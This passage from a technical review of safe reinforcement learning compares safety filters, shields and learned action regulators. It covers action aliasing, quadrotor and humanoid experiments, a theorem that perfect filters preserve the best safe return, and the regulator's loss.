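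In the two balancing tasks, the target lies in the middle of the safe region, so the filter's corrections mostly also move the system toward the target. In the seeker task, at least one obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, and the shortest safe path runs close to it.

Each setting had seven training runs, and the penalty weights were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows mean returns with TD3, where higher (closer to zero) is better. For the three remedies, it shows the mean return at the best of the four weights.

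| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With correction loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave much lower returns in three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. This fits the argument about the Jacobian. With the better of its two remedies, the same arrangement matched or beat the environment-side filter with a penalty in every task, according to the paper's statistical tests. The penalty critic did best in three tasks, while the simpler correction loss did better for the seeker, where the best actions lie on the boundary anyway. However,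 differentiating through the filter made training take 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

The remedies look somewhat better in the table than they would in practice, because each had four attempts and the plain versions had one. The wrong weight can lower the return substantially. In the pendulum task, TD3 with the filter in the environment hardly ever triggered the filter, so a penalty had little to fix, and adding one with weight 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

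A2C showed the worst case of aliasing, and a penalty helped it on the pendulum but not in the seeker task. On the pendulum, A2C's final return without a penalty was −177, and the filter still intervened 170 times per test on average. A penalty with weight 0.5 raised the return to −25 and reduced the average to less than one intervention. In the seeker task, every penalty weight made A2C worse. The return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −22.0 at weight 0.1 and −56.1 at weight 2, while interventions rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task when the two conflict, and to how well A2C was already doing.

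### Training a quadrotor under a filter

Filtering causes aliasing, but it could also have a large benefit, because an agent that cannot enter unsafe states spends none of its training there. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects using the predictive safety filter described earlier and PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm.

A simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. At each of the 250 steps it earned exp(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from the reference point, so a perfect flight would score 250. The drone also had to stay within limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so following the path exactly would break them.

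In filtered training, the filter corrected every action, the reward penalized the squared correction with a weight α, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. Unfiltered training had none of these features, but some runs used a fixed penalty for each step that broke a limit. Each setting used five random seeds. The trained policies then flew from 100 safe starting states, with and without the filter.

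| Training | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of inputs, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
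| Filtered, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Filtering almost eliminated violations during training. Some remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints, which let the filter plan to exceed a limit slightly, with a penalty that grew with the size of the excess. Without this allowance, the optimisation would sometimes have had no solution, leaving the filter with no action to execute. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a general weakness of hard projection, which is undefined when no safe action exists. Softening the constraints avoids the problem but gives up the strict guarantee that they will be met. No violations occurred in the final test flights with the filter.

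The best filtered policy scored 7% higher than the policy trained without a filter or a penalty, but only 2% higher than the best unfiltered policy. Each score had a spread of about 14 points, so the 2% difference is too small to count as an improvement.

Filtering had a clearer effect on the speed of learning. To pass a return of 200, unfiltered training without a penalty needed 2.5 times as many interactions with the environment as filtered training, and the better unfiltered versions needed 1.8 times as many. But each filtered training step took about five times as long to compute (11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3) because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. As a result, filtered training took about twice as long to reach the same return in this simulator. That difference in training time would change on a real drone or in a slower simulator.

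Not all of the saving comes from overriding actions. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three changes separately, safe starting states alone improved convergence considerably. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found inconsistencies that favoured the safe methods, such as giving only the safe agents an easier range of starting states. Correcting these inconsistencies removed almost all of the claimed improvements. A fairer test of filtering itself would compare the filtered agent with an unfiltered agent that also has safe starting states.

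### Chattering

The last column of the quadrotor table measures chattering, the jerky motion that results when a policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. The measure divides the change in rotor commands between consecutive steps by the length of the step, then combines the results into a single number.

The cart chatters if, for example, its policy proposes an acceleration of 3 at every step and the filter replaces unsafe proposals with full braking. Starting from 0.8 m/s, the cart brakes to 0.4, accelerates to 0.7 and then to 1.0, brakes to 0.6, accelerates to 0.9, brakes to 0.5, and accelerates back to 0.8, where the cycle repeats. Although each override is correct on its own, the cart averages only 0.7 m/s when the limit would have allowed a steady 1.0.

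A policy trained without a filter has not adapted to one, and in the quadrotor study the filter lowered the returns of all such policies. Training with the filter and a correction penalty of α = 1 roughly halved the rate of change of the inputs compared with unfiltered training without a penalty, and larger values of α reduced it further. The fixed penalty for violations had a similar effect, so learning to keep away from the limits seems to help with or without the filter during training.

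Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested policies on a real Crazyflie drone after training them in a more detailed simulator with noise and varied dynamics. With the filter on, the drone flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375. Over five flights per setting, the return averaged 316 for filtered training with α = 1, 312 for unfiltered training with a violation penalty of 1, and 264 for unfiltered training without a penalty. The simple violation penalty was therefore almost as good as filtering in final performance. During training, however, the drone broke the limits on 14.3% of steps with the penalty, compared with 6.3% with filtering and 47.7% with neither. The filter made each step only about 14% slower because the simulator was already slow.

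The hardware experiment also depended on unfiltered flights, which provided the data for the filter's model of the real drone. The largest prediction error in those data was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the researchers allowed for errors only up to 0.052. The filter's formal guarantee does not cover larger errors.

### Dependence on the filter

At α = 1, the quadrotor's return fell from 214 to 31 when the filter was switched off. Aliasing, in which the filter maps different proposed actions to the same executed action, can cause such a drop. For example, if a filter caps a cart's acceleration at 2, a policy that proposes 4 performs just as well as one that proposes 2, so training does little to correct the policy that proposes 4. Without the filter, the cart would accelerate at 4 and immediately exceed its limit.

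A large enough correction penalty supplies that reason. At α = 10, the quadrotor's average return was the same with and without the filter, but returns varied much more between flights without it. Every policy in the study still broke the limits without the filter, including those trained with α = 100. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with a penalty.

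Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger study of whether agents come to depend on the filter. They trained 880 agents with one on-policy and one off-policy algorithm, using ten random seeds per setting, and tested the agents with and without the filter. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, and that on-policy algorithms benefit more from the filter than off-policy ones.

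Of the filters compared, the one that helped learning most switches to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set. This is surprising, because replacement maps at least as many different proposals to the same action as projection does. Replacement may help because it makes the rewards differ on either side of the boundary. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 2, the cart accelerates at 2, but if it proposes 2.1, the cart brakes hard and loses speed. A policy that tries both can learn to stay below the limit without a separate penalty.

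A policy's dependence on the filter is harmless if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) considers it essential to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy can learn strategies that avoid needless overrides. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach with a learned filter and add no safety penalty to the task reward. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering a protected area. Their method reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of an unfiltered policy's return. Aliasing did not prevent PPO from learning a good policy in this task, even without a penalty on corrections.

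### Training with a filter and deploying without one

Some robots cannot easily run a filter after training. The filter needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state, which noisy sensors may not provide, and it uses computing time, which is limited on a walking robot. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters actions only during training, to try to produce a policy that is safe without the filter.

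Their filter uses a control barrier function h on a simplified model of the robot, in which the action is a velocity v. For obstacle avoidance, h(q) is the distance from position q to the nearest obstacle, and the barrier condition from the previous section becomes

∇h(q)ᵀv ≥ −αh(q).

Here α is a constant, unrelated to the penalty weight in the quadrotor study. With one constraint, the nearest permitted velocity has a simple formula, as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, so the filter can run in thousands of parallel simulations. Strictly, the condition applies to continuous motion, but Yang and colleagues prove that in a simulation with short time steps it can fail only by a small margin, which shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter.

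During training, the agent also receives an extra reward that is never positive:

min(∇h(q)ᵀv + αh(q), 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one and σ is a constant. The first term measures how far the proposal falls short of the safety condition. The rest depends on the size of the correction and never goes below −1, which keeps it from overwhelming the task reward. For example, suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, α is 2 and σ is 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter executes 1 m/s and the extra reward is −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13.

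Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the extra reward separately in a simulated navigation task. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall, in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Extra reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

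When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. A likely reason is that the task reward already penalized collisions, but the filter prevented them during training, so the agent couldn't learn from the penalty.

The extra reward accounts for nearly all of the success when the robot is deployed without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 trials. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Again with no filter at deployment, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of environments, against 87.6% for the extra reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up convergence.

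The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and tested it on hardware without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the barrier function stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for the physical robot. In the navigation task without disturbances, switching off the filter raised the combined method's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

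## Does training under a filter lower the best return a policy can reach?

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter leaves the best safe return unchanged. They describe the belief that a filter puts the best policies out of reach, however long the agent trains, as a common misconception. Filters in practice are rarely perfect, though, and an overcautious one can lower the best return considerably. This limit is separate from action aliasing, which can slow an agent's learning or leave it stuck.

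### Where the belief comes from

One work they cite for this belief is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020). Among other methods, it examines Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return of every action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If a filter then projects that action onto the safe set, the result is not necessarily the best safe action.

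Suppose the cart from the earlier example is moving at 0.8 m/s towards a gate that is about to close. Accelerating at 3 m/s² gets it through, and braking at 1 m/s² stops it well before the gate. Accelerating at 2 m/s² makes it scrape the gate, which lowers the reward but breaks no safety limit. The agent chooses to accelerate at 3 m/s², and the filter reduces this to 2 m/s², the highest acceleration the speed limit allows. The filtered action is the worst of the three, and braking would have been the best safe one.

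Gros and colleagues avoid this loss by having the agent choose the safe action with the highest estimated value. They also derive corrections for actor-critic methods, whose gradients are otherwise biased. The loss therefore comes from ignoring the filter when choosing or learning actions.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues compare two decision processes. The safety-critical Markov decision process is an ordinary one with an added set F of failure states. The agent maximises its expected discounted return subject to

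Pr[sₜ is not in F, for all t] = 1.

Let Ω* be the largest safe set, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside Ω*. Oh and colleagues show that a policy meets the constraint from every starting state in Ω* only if it never takes an unsafe action.

The filtered Markov decision process has no constraint. Its states are those in Ω*, and the agent may propose any action a, but the environment responds to the filtered action φ(s,a):

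P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s,a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s,a)).

When the cart is moving at 0.8 m/s, the safety-critical process allows only accelerations from −4 to 2, while the filtered process accepts any proposed acceleration from −4 to 4 and executes a safe one.

### The optimality theorem

Let V_safe be the best return in the safety-critical process from some starting state in Ω*, and V_filter the best return in the filtered process from the same state. Two inequalities show that they are equal:

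- V_filter ≥ V_safe. A safe policy proposes only safe actions, and a perfect filter leaves those unchanged. Every safe policy therefore earns the same return with the filter as without it.
- V_filter ≤ V_safe. Whatever a policy proposes, the filter executes a safe action. The policy and the filter together therefore behave like a safe policy, and no safe policy earns more than V_safe.

By the same reasoning, if training produces a policy within ε of the best filtered return, that policy and the filter together are within ε of the best safe return. The choice of replacement action doesn't affect the best return either, so it is the same for projection and full braking, although one may be much easier to learn with than the other.

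The theorem also covers convergence. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges on this one, provided its usual conditions hold, such as trying the relevant actions often enough.

Similar results already existed for shields when Oh and colleagues presented their theorem as the first of its kind. Alshiekh and colleagues had treated a shielded environment as a new Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a shield can keep the probability of failure below a limit and still admit an optimal policy. The theorem of Oh and colleagues requires a failure probability of exactly zero and also applies to continuous states and actions.

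### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The filter is perfect, so it has to be based on the exact largest safe set.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time.
- The same filter runs during training and deployment.

The theorem's benchmark for filtered training is the best safe policy, which may earn less than an unsafe one. If the cart's reward is its speed, the cart would earn more by breaking the speed limit. The quadrotor could earn a perfect return only by leaving its permitted area. Under the theorem, this lost return is due to the safety limit, not the filter.

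Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. The theorem also does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the best policy, and aliasing can still leave an actor stuck at a poor action. Some convergence proofs still hold with a filter, including the one for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each pair of state and action. Algorithms that use neural networks generally have no such proof, with or without a filter.

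### The cost of an overcautious filter

Suppose the cart's reward is its speed, and a perfect filter would let it travel at 1.0 m/s. If uncertainty about the model makes the filter limit the cart to 0.9 m/s, the best return falls by 10%, and more training cannot recover the loss.

The two inequalities still hold for a safe set smaller than Ω*, as long as the filter doesn't change any action that keeps the system inside that set. The agent can then reach the best return available within the smaller set. How much return it loses depends on the task. A cart that only needs to travel at 0.7 m/s loses nothing, but in the hallway simulation described earlier, two of the three filters kept the robot from reaching its goal.

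More data can make a filter less cautious. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues build a shield from sampled transitions. For each unknown probability, they calculate a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and the shield uses the worst value in that range.

This shield also tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. If the budget is 0.1 and the agent takes an action that fails with probability 0.1, the budget falls to zero and the agent can then take only harmless actions. The probabilistic shield described earlier had no such budget, so repeated risks could add up.

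Suppose an action fails with probability 0.05, but the samples so far show only that the probability is at most 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the shield lets the agent choose this action at most half the time, even if the alternative is harmless. Once more samples bring the upper estimate down to 0.1, the agent can choose it every time it first faces the decision. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every policy that would be safe for all probabilities in the ranges. The lost return therefore comes from uncertainty about the probabilities, and in their experiments the return recovered as the number of samples grew.

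A designer could instead accept more risk to avoid losing return. *ProSh* (2025) calculates what this costs when a shield relies on a learned cost critic. Let d be the cost budget, Δ the critic's largest error and γ_c the discount factor for costs. To be sure of keeping the best policy, the shield has to start with a risk allowance of d + 2Δ. The guarantee on the expected cost then weakens to

d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ_c).

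With d = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, this comes to 1.12, more than eleven times the budget. The actual cost may well be far lower, but the guarantee is of little use unless the critic is very accurate.

### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on a simulated car with two independently driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The car received 72 sensor readings in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid.

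The researchers therefore approximated a perfect filter with reinforcement learning. They trained a safety agent in the simulator for two million steps, which gave them a fallback policy and a learned safety value for each state. From these they built two filters:

- The value-based filter compares the learned safety value with a threshold, like the filter of Sue and colleagues.
- The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. It executes a proposal only if, in simulation, the fallback policy can then slow the car almost to a halt within 100 steps without failing.

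A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so the rollout-based filter is reliable even if the fallback policy is imperfect.

Oh and colleagues trained the task policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards varied actions. They compared these policies with SAC without a filter, where an episode ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost. Training lasted 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task, with five random seeds per method.

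| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | None | About the same as plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, fewer than without a filter | Some, fewer than without a filter | About the same as plain SAC | About the same as plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Second most | Most | High | Below the rollout-based filter |
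| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower | Very low |

Filtering did not lower the final return in either task. This supports the practical version of the claim, that a good enough filter need not lower the return, but it doesn't directly test the theorem, because neither filter was known to be perfect and nobody knew the best safe return.

In the Circle task, the rollout-based filter also made learning faster. Fast driving near a wall often ends in a collision, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter gave the agent more useful driving experience. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoided the obstacles anyway, so the filter made less difference.

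The comparison with CPO is less informative. When Oh and colleagues trained CPO to convergence, it matched the other methods in the Goal task and plain SAC in the Circle task. They state that all methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists 64 neurons per layer for CPO and 256 for SAC.

The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, so they leave out the failures in the simulator that taught the safety agent what was dangerous. The safety agent had already trained for 20 times as many steps as the Goal policy and 13 times as many as the Circle policy. The value-based filter also needed a threshold, which the researchers chose by trying several values and comparing the returns and violations.

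The value-based filter needs the simulator only beforehand, but the rollout-based filter has to simulate up to 100 steps ahead before every action. In this experiment, the forecast came from the same simulator the car was driving in, so the absence of violations shows what such a filter can do with an accurate model. A physical car would need a separate simulator that predicted its motion closely, the kind of prior knowledge Dawood and colleagues want to avoid.

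Preparing a filter is easier to justify if several tasks share it. Engineers can train the filter once and reuse it for every new task, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Filters that become less cautious

Training a filter by letting an agent fail is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive robot. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the filter inside a learned model of the environment instead. Several networks predict the next state, and where they disagree, the model is probably unreliable. The filter learns to avoid failures and these regions. The filtered agent then collects new data, which improves the model, so the next filter can permit more actions.

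The theorem assumes that the filter stays fixed during training. Eisele and colleagues train a new task policy from scratch for each filter, so each policy trains under only one.

They tested the method with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal at the edge of its permitted range. No run of this task had more than one failure. In the other, a two-legged robot had to walk. In both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. These counts exclude failures while the initial data was collected, and for the other safe methods they exclude an equally long period at the start.

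The returns were at least as good as those of the other safe methods, but a similar model-based method without any safety mechanism consistently earned more. On the walking robot, the return was good but stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the reliable region is hard to expand in a system with 17 state variables. Caution may therefore explain some of the lost return, but part of the gap could also come from rewards that only an unsafe policy can earn.

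### Choosing a better replacement

Under the theorem, the choice of replacement action does not affect the best return because the policy trains with the filter and can adapt to it. But if engineers add a filter only at deployment, or the environment changes after training, a poor replacement action can greatly reduce the return. For example, a filter that stops a robot in front of every obstacle is safe, but it may prevent the robot from ever getting past one.

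Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. This helps only if the ranking reflects what the agent should do once its usual route is blocked. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a shield that updates the agent's value estimates before choosing a replacement action. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also trains on transitions generated by a model of the environment.

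The shield checks whether the agent's policy would remain safe over the next N steps, where the designer sets N. If it would, the agent continues. Otherwise, the shield makes a temporary copy of the agent's action values for all nearby states. It then simulates many transitions using only safe actions and updates the copy with the results. The agent picks its next action from the updated copy, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one to avoid endless loops. A final check ensures that the action is safe.

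The original values stay unchanged because the danger may be temporary. If a closed gate permanently lowered the value of walking through it, the agent might keep avoiding the gate after it opened.

Jin and colleagues show that the updated values converge to the optimal values for the shielded environment if the model is complete, the horizon covers every state the agent can reach, and the environment does not change. In practice, Jin and colleagues use much shorter horizons.

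The shield experiments used small grid worlds of 36 or 49 cells. The agent trained in one layout and then had to reach its goal in another. In one test, new obstacles blocked the usual route. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the number of steps relative to the shortest possible path, averaged over several starting cells.

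| Method | New obstacles | Delayed gate | Computing time per step, new obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new layout | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.72 s |
| Shield that stops the agent | Never arrives | 1.000 | – |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 | – |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.15 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.76 s |

With a horizon of only one step, the agent found a way round the new obstacles without retraining, though its path was about 6% longer than necessary. Jin and colleagues attribute the excess to occasional random actions. The simple shield did best at the gate because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the long way round would have been better, but the simple shield would have kept the agent waiting.

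The method still needs a safety controller built beforehand, and moving obstacles would make the shield much more restrictive. An obstacle that can move one cell per step might be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half the cells in each of these grids. To guarantee safety, the shield would have to keep the agent out of all 25 cells.

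## How does a regulator scale actions without a model of the system?

The regulator followed earlier work on filters. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the doctoral thesis of the regulator paper's first author, Elnagdi (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate around obstacles under a predictive safety filter. The filter prevented every collision, but in the harder environments, robots with the filter reached fewer goals than robots trained with any other method in the comparison. The filter also had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The regulator uses a neural network instead of the solver, and predictions of cost learned during training instead of the model's forecast.

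### One step of training

In the method of Dawood and colleagues, each step of training runs as follows:

1. The policy reads the state s and proposes an action a.
2. Two cost critics each predict the future cost of a. The higher prediction is called ĉ.
3. The regulator reads s, a and ĉ, and outputs ρ, which has one factor for each component of the action.
4. The robot executes the scaled action ã = ρ⊙a, and the environment returns a reward r, a cost c and the next state s′.
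5. The replay buffer stores s, ã, r, c and s′.
6. The program draws a batch of stored steps and uses it to update the reward critic, the policy, the cost critics and the regulator.

The regulator and the cost critics are small networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. The policy and its reward critic come unchanged from a standard off-policy algorithm, either SAC or TD3.

TD3 already uses two critics for the reward and takes the lower prediction, because a policy tends to drift towards actions whose returns a critic overestimates. For costs, underestimation is the dangerous error, so the regulator receives the higher prediction.

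The critics learn only from executed actions, but in step 2 they evaluate the raw proposal. If the regulator has been halving every proposed acceleration of 3, few stored steps contain an acceleration of 3, so the critics' estimate for it is largely extrapolated from smaller accelerations.

### Learning to predict cost

The reward critic and the cost critics use the same kind of update:

Q_r(s, ã) ← r + γ E[Q_r(s′, ã′)]

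Q_c(s, ã) ← c + γ E[Q_c(s′, ã′)]

Here ã′ is the action that the current policy and regulator would together execute in the next state.

The second update carries information about a violation back to the actions that led to it. Suppose an acceleration brings the cart to 0.99 m/s, just below its limit of 1.0, and half the time the next action takes it over the limit. The first action has no cost of its own, but if γ is 0.99 and no further violations follow, its predicted cost approaches 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5.

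A shield also searches backward, but it covers every outcome the engineer's model allows and assumes the worst one. The cost critics average over outcomes the agent has experienced, so they can miss dangers it hasn't encountered. Their predictions also assume that the regulator will keep scaling later actions.

### Why the method uses off-policy algorithms

These updates require the action the robot executed and what followed, but not the action the policy proposed, so the replay buffer can store the executed action ã without the proposal. To update the policy or the regulator at a stored state, the program draws a new proposal from the current policy.

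Elnagdi argues that on-policy algorithms such as PPO do not fit this design. PPO compares how probable each recorded action is under the new policy and under the old one, and uses the ratio to keep updates small. Suppose the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. It proposes 3, and the regulator executes 1.5. If an update lowers the mean to 2.9, the probability density at 3 falls by 2%, but the density at 1.5 rises by 79%. Recording the executed action would therefore make a small change in the policy look like a large one.

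PPO could record the proposed action instead, as Krasowski and colleagues suggest for on-policy algorithms used with a safety filter. The regulator would then count as part of the environment, so the environment would keep changing as the regulator learned. Off-policy learning is therefore simpler, but probably not the only option.

### The regulator's loss

The regulator learns by minimising

β·Q_c(s, ρ⊙a) − λ·log ρ,

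where β and λ are positive weights set by the designer. The first term is the predicted cost of the scaled action. The second is a penalty for shrinking the action, with a logarithm for each factor. The formula does not specify how to combine the logarithms when there are several factors. Adding them is the natural reading.

With the first term alone, the regulator could minimise its loss by shrinking every action to zero, which would stop the robot. The logarithm prevents this because −log ρ grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. This penalty is 0 when ρ is 1, 0.69 when ρ is one half, 2.3 when ρ is a tenth and 4.6 when ρ is a hundredth. Dawood and colleagues add a small constant to ρ inside the logarithm to keep the calculation stable. The constant makes the penalty finite at zero but hardly changes it elsewhere.

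The weights determine how much the regulator shrinks actions for a given reduction in predicted cost. Dawood and colleagues recommend β = 10 and λ = 0.0015. With these values, halving one scaling factor adds 0.0015 × 0.69, or about 0.001, to the loss, and reducing the predicted cost by 0.0001 lowers the loss by about the same amount. If each violation has a cost of 1, the regulator should halve a motor's action when doing so reduces the expected number of violations by about 0.0001.

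The regulator's penalty depends on how much the action shrinks, not on how much reward the robot loses. The thesis contrasts this with Safety Editor, which it describes as the closest existing method. Safety Editor trains a second agent to modify unsafe actions and penalises that agent for lowering the expected return. The second agent can replace the proposed action entirely, whereas a regulator can only shrink it.

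### A regulator as a learned clip

Dawood and colleagues note that the best factors have no general formula, because predicted cost is usually a nonlinear function of the action. The regulator approaches them through repeated gradient steps. But if the cost function is simple enough, the best factor can be calculated by hand, as in the following derivation, which is not in their paper.

Let the cart's predicted cost be 0.0001 times the executed acceleration, with β = 10 and λ = 0.0015. If the policy proposes 3 m/s², the loss depends on the factor as follows:

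| Factor | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Cost term (thousandths) | Shrinking penalty (thousandths) | Total (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 2.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 3.75 |

The best factor is 0.5. At the minimum, a slightly larger action would add as much to the cost term as it takes off the penalty. Writing u for the executed acceleration, this means β × 0.0001 = λ/u, so

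u = λ/(β × 0.0001) = 1.5.

This result does not depend on the proposal. The regulator scales proposals of 2, 3 and 4 by factors of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375, so all three become an acceleration of 1.5. A proposal of 1 is already below 1.5, and the regulator cannot enlarge it, so its best factor is 1.

The same holds for any cost function and any number of motors. Let uᵢ = ρᵢaᵢ be the executed action of motor i, with aᵢ ≠ 0. Then log ρᵢ = log|uᵢ| − log|aᵢ|, and the loss becomes

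β·Q_c(s, u) − λ·Σ log|uᵢ| + λ·Σ log|aᵢ|.

The last sum does not depend on u, so it does not affect which u is best. The proposal therefore matters only because each uᵢ must have the same sign as aᵢ and be no larger in size.

An exactly trained regulator therefore learns to clip actions. It leaves small actions unchanged and reduces larger ones to a maximum that depends on the state. With several motors, the maximum for one can also depend on the actions proposed for the others, because the cost may depend on the combination. The clipping can be less regular than in the cart example if the predicted cost rises and falls several times as the action grows.

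Clipping causes action aliasing, just as projection does. A fixed factor of 0.5 would give different accelerations for proposals of 2, 3 and 4, but the best factor falls as the proposal grows, so all three become 1.5. If the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, about 93% of them are above 1.5, and the cart would accelerate at exactly 1.5 on all of those steps. The corresponding share under the projection filter was 84%.

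A real regulator only approximates the best scaling factors. It might turn proposed actions of 2, 3 and 4 into 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7, which would preserve some of the variety. Dawood and colleagues infer from their robots' high returns that scaling does not hinder exploration. A more direct test would give a trained regulator several proposed actions in the same state and compare its outputs.

### What makes the regulator intervene

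Dawood and colleagues describe the reduction as proportional to predicted risk, but the best factor under the loss depends on how quickly the predicted cost rises with the action, not on how high it is. Adding 5 to the predicted cost of every action in a state would leave the best factors unchanged. If a violation will happen whatever the robot does, the loss provides no incentive to scale the action.

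The cart's real cost jumps, rather than rising gradually, once acceleration exceeds 2 and the cart breaks its speed limit. If the critics predicted this jump perfectly and predicted no later violations, the best executed action for any proposal above 2 would be exactly 2, the same as with a projection filter.

Gradient steps could not find that optimum, though. The predicted cost is flat on either side of the jump, so only the penalty for shrinking the action would have a slope, and it would push the factor towards 1. Training therefore relies on the critics smoothing the jump into a slope, either because the outcomes are noisy or neural networks blur sharp edges. If the slope starts below 2, the regulator will usually clip the acceleration earlier than the projection filter does.

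Elnagdi reports a 500-step run of a trained regulator on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The regulator reduced the actions of joints it associated with higher costs and left the others largely unchanged. The critics initially predicted more cost than occurred. The run shows that the scaling factors differ between joints, but not how the regulator would scale different proposed actions in the same state.

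Dawood and colleagues also tried a simpler regulator that scales the whole action by a single factor. It performed about as well in most of their locomotion tasks but failed to learn in Humanoid, the most complex of them. They suggest that different joints carry different risks in Humanoid, so the regulator needs to scale each joint's action separately.

In theory, a single factor has an advantage for exploration because it preserves the direction of the proposal. The proposals (3, 1) and (1, 3) would remain different actions, whereas separate factors could turn both into (1, 1). Separate factors, the version of the regulator that works on the hardest robot, can therefore erase more of the variety in the proposals.

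### Which gradients reach the policy

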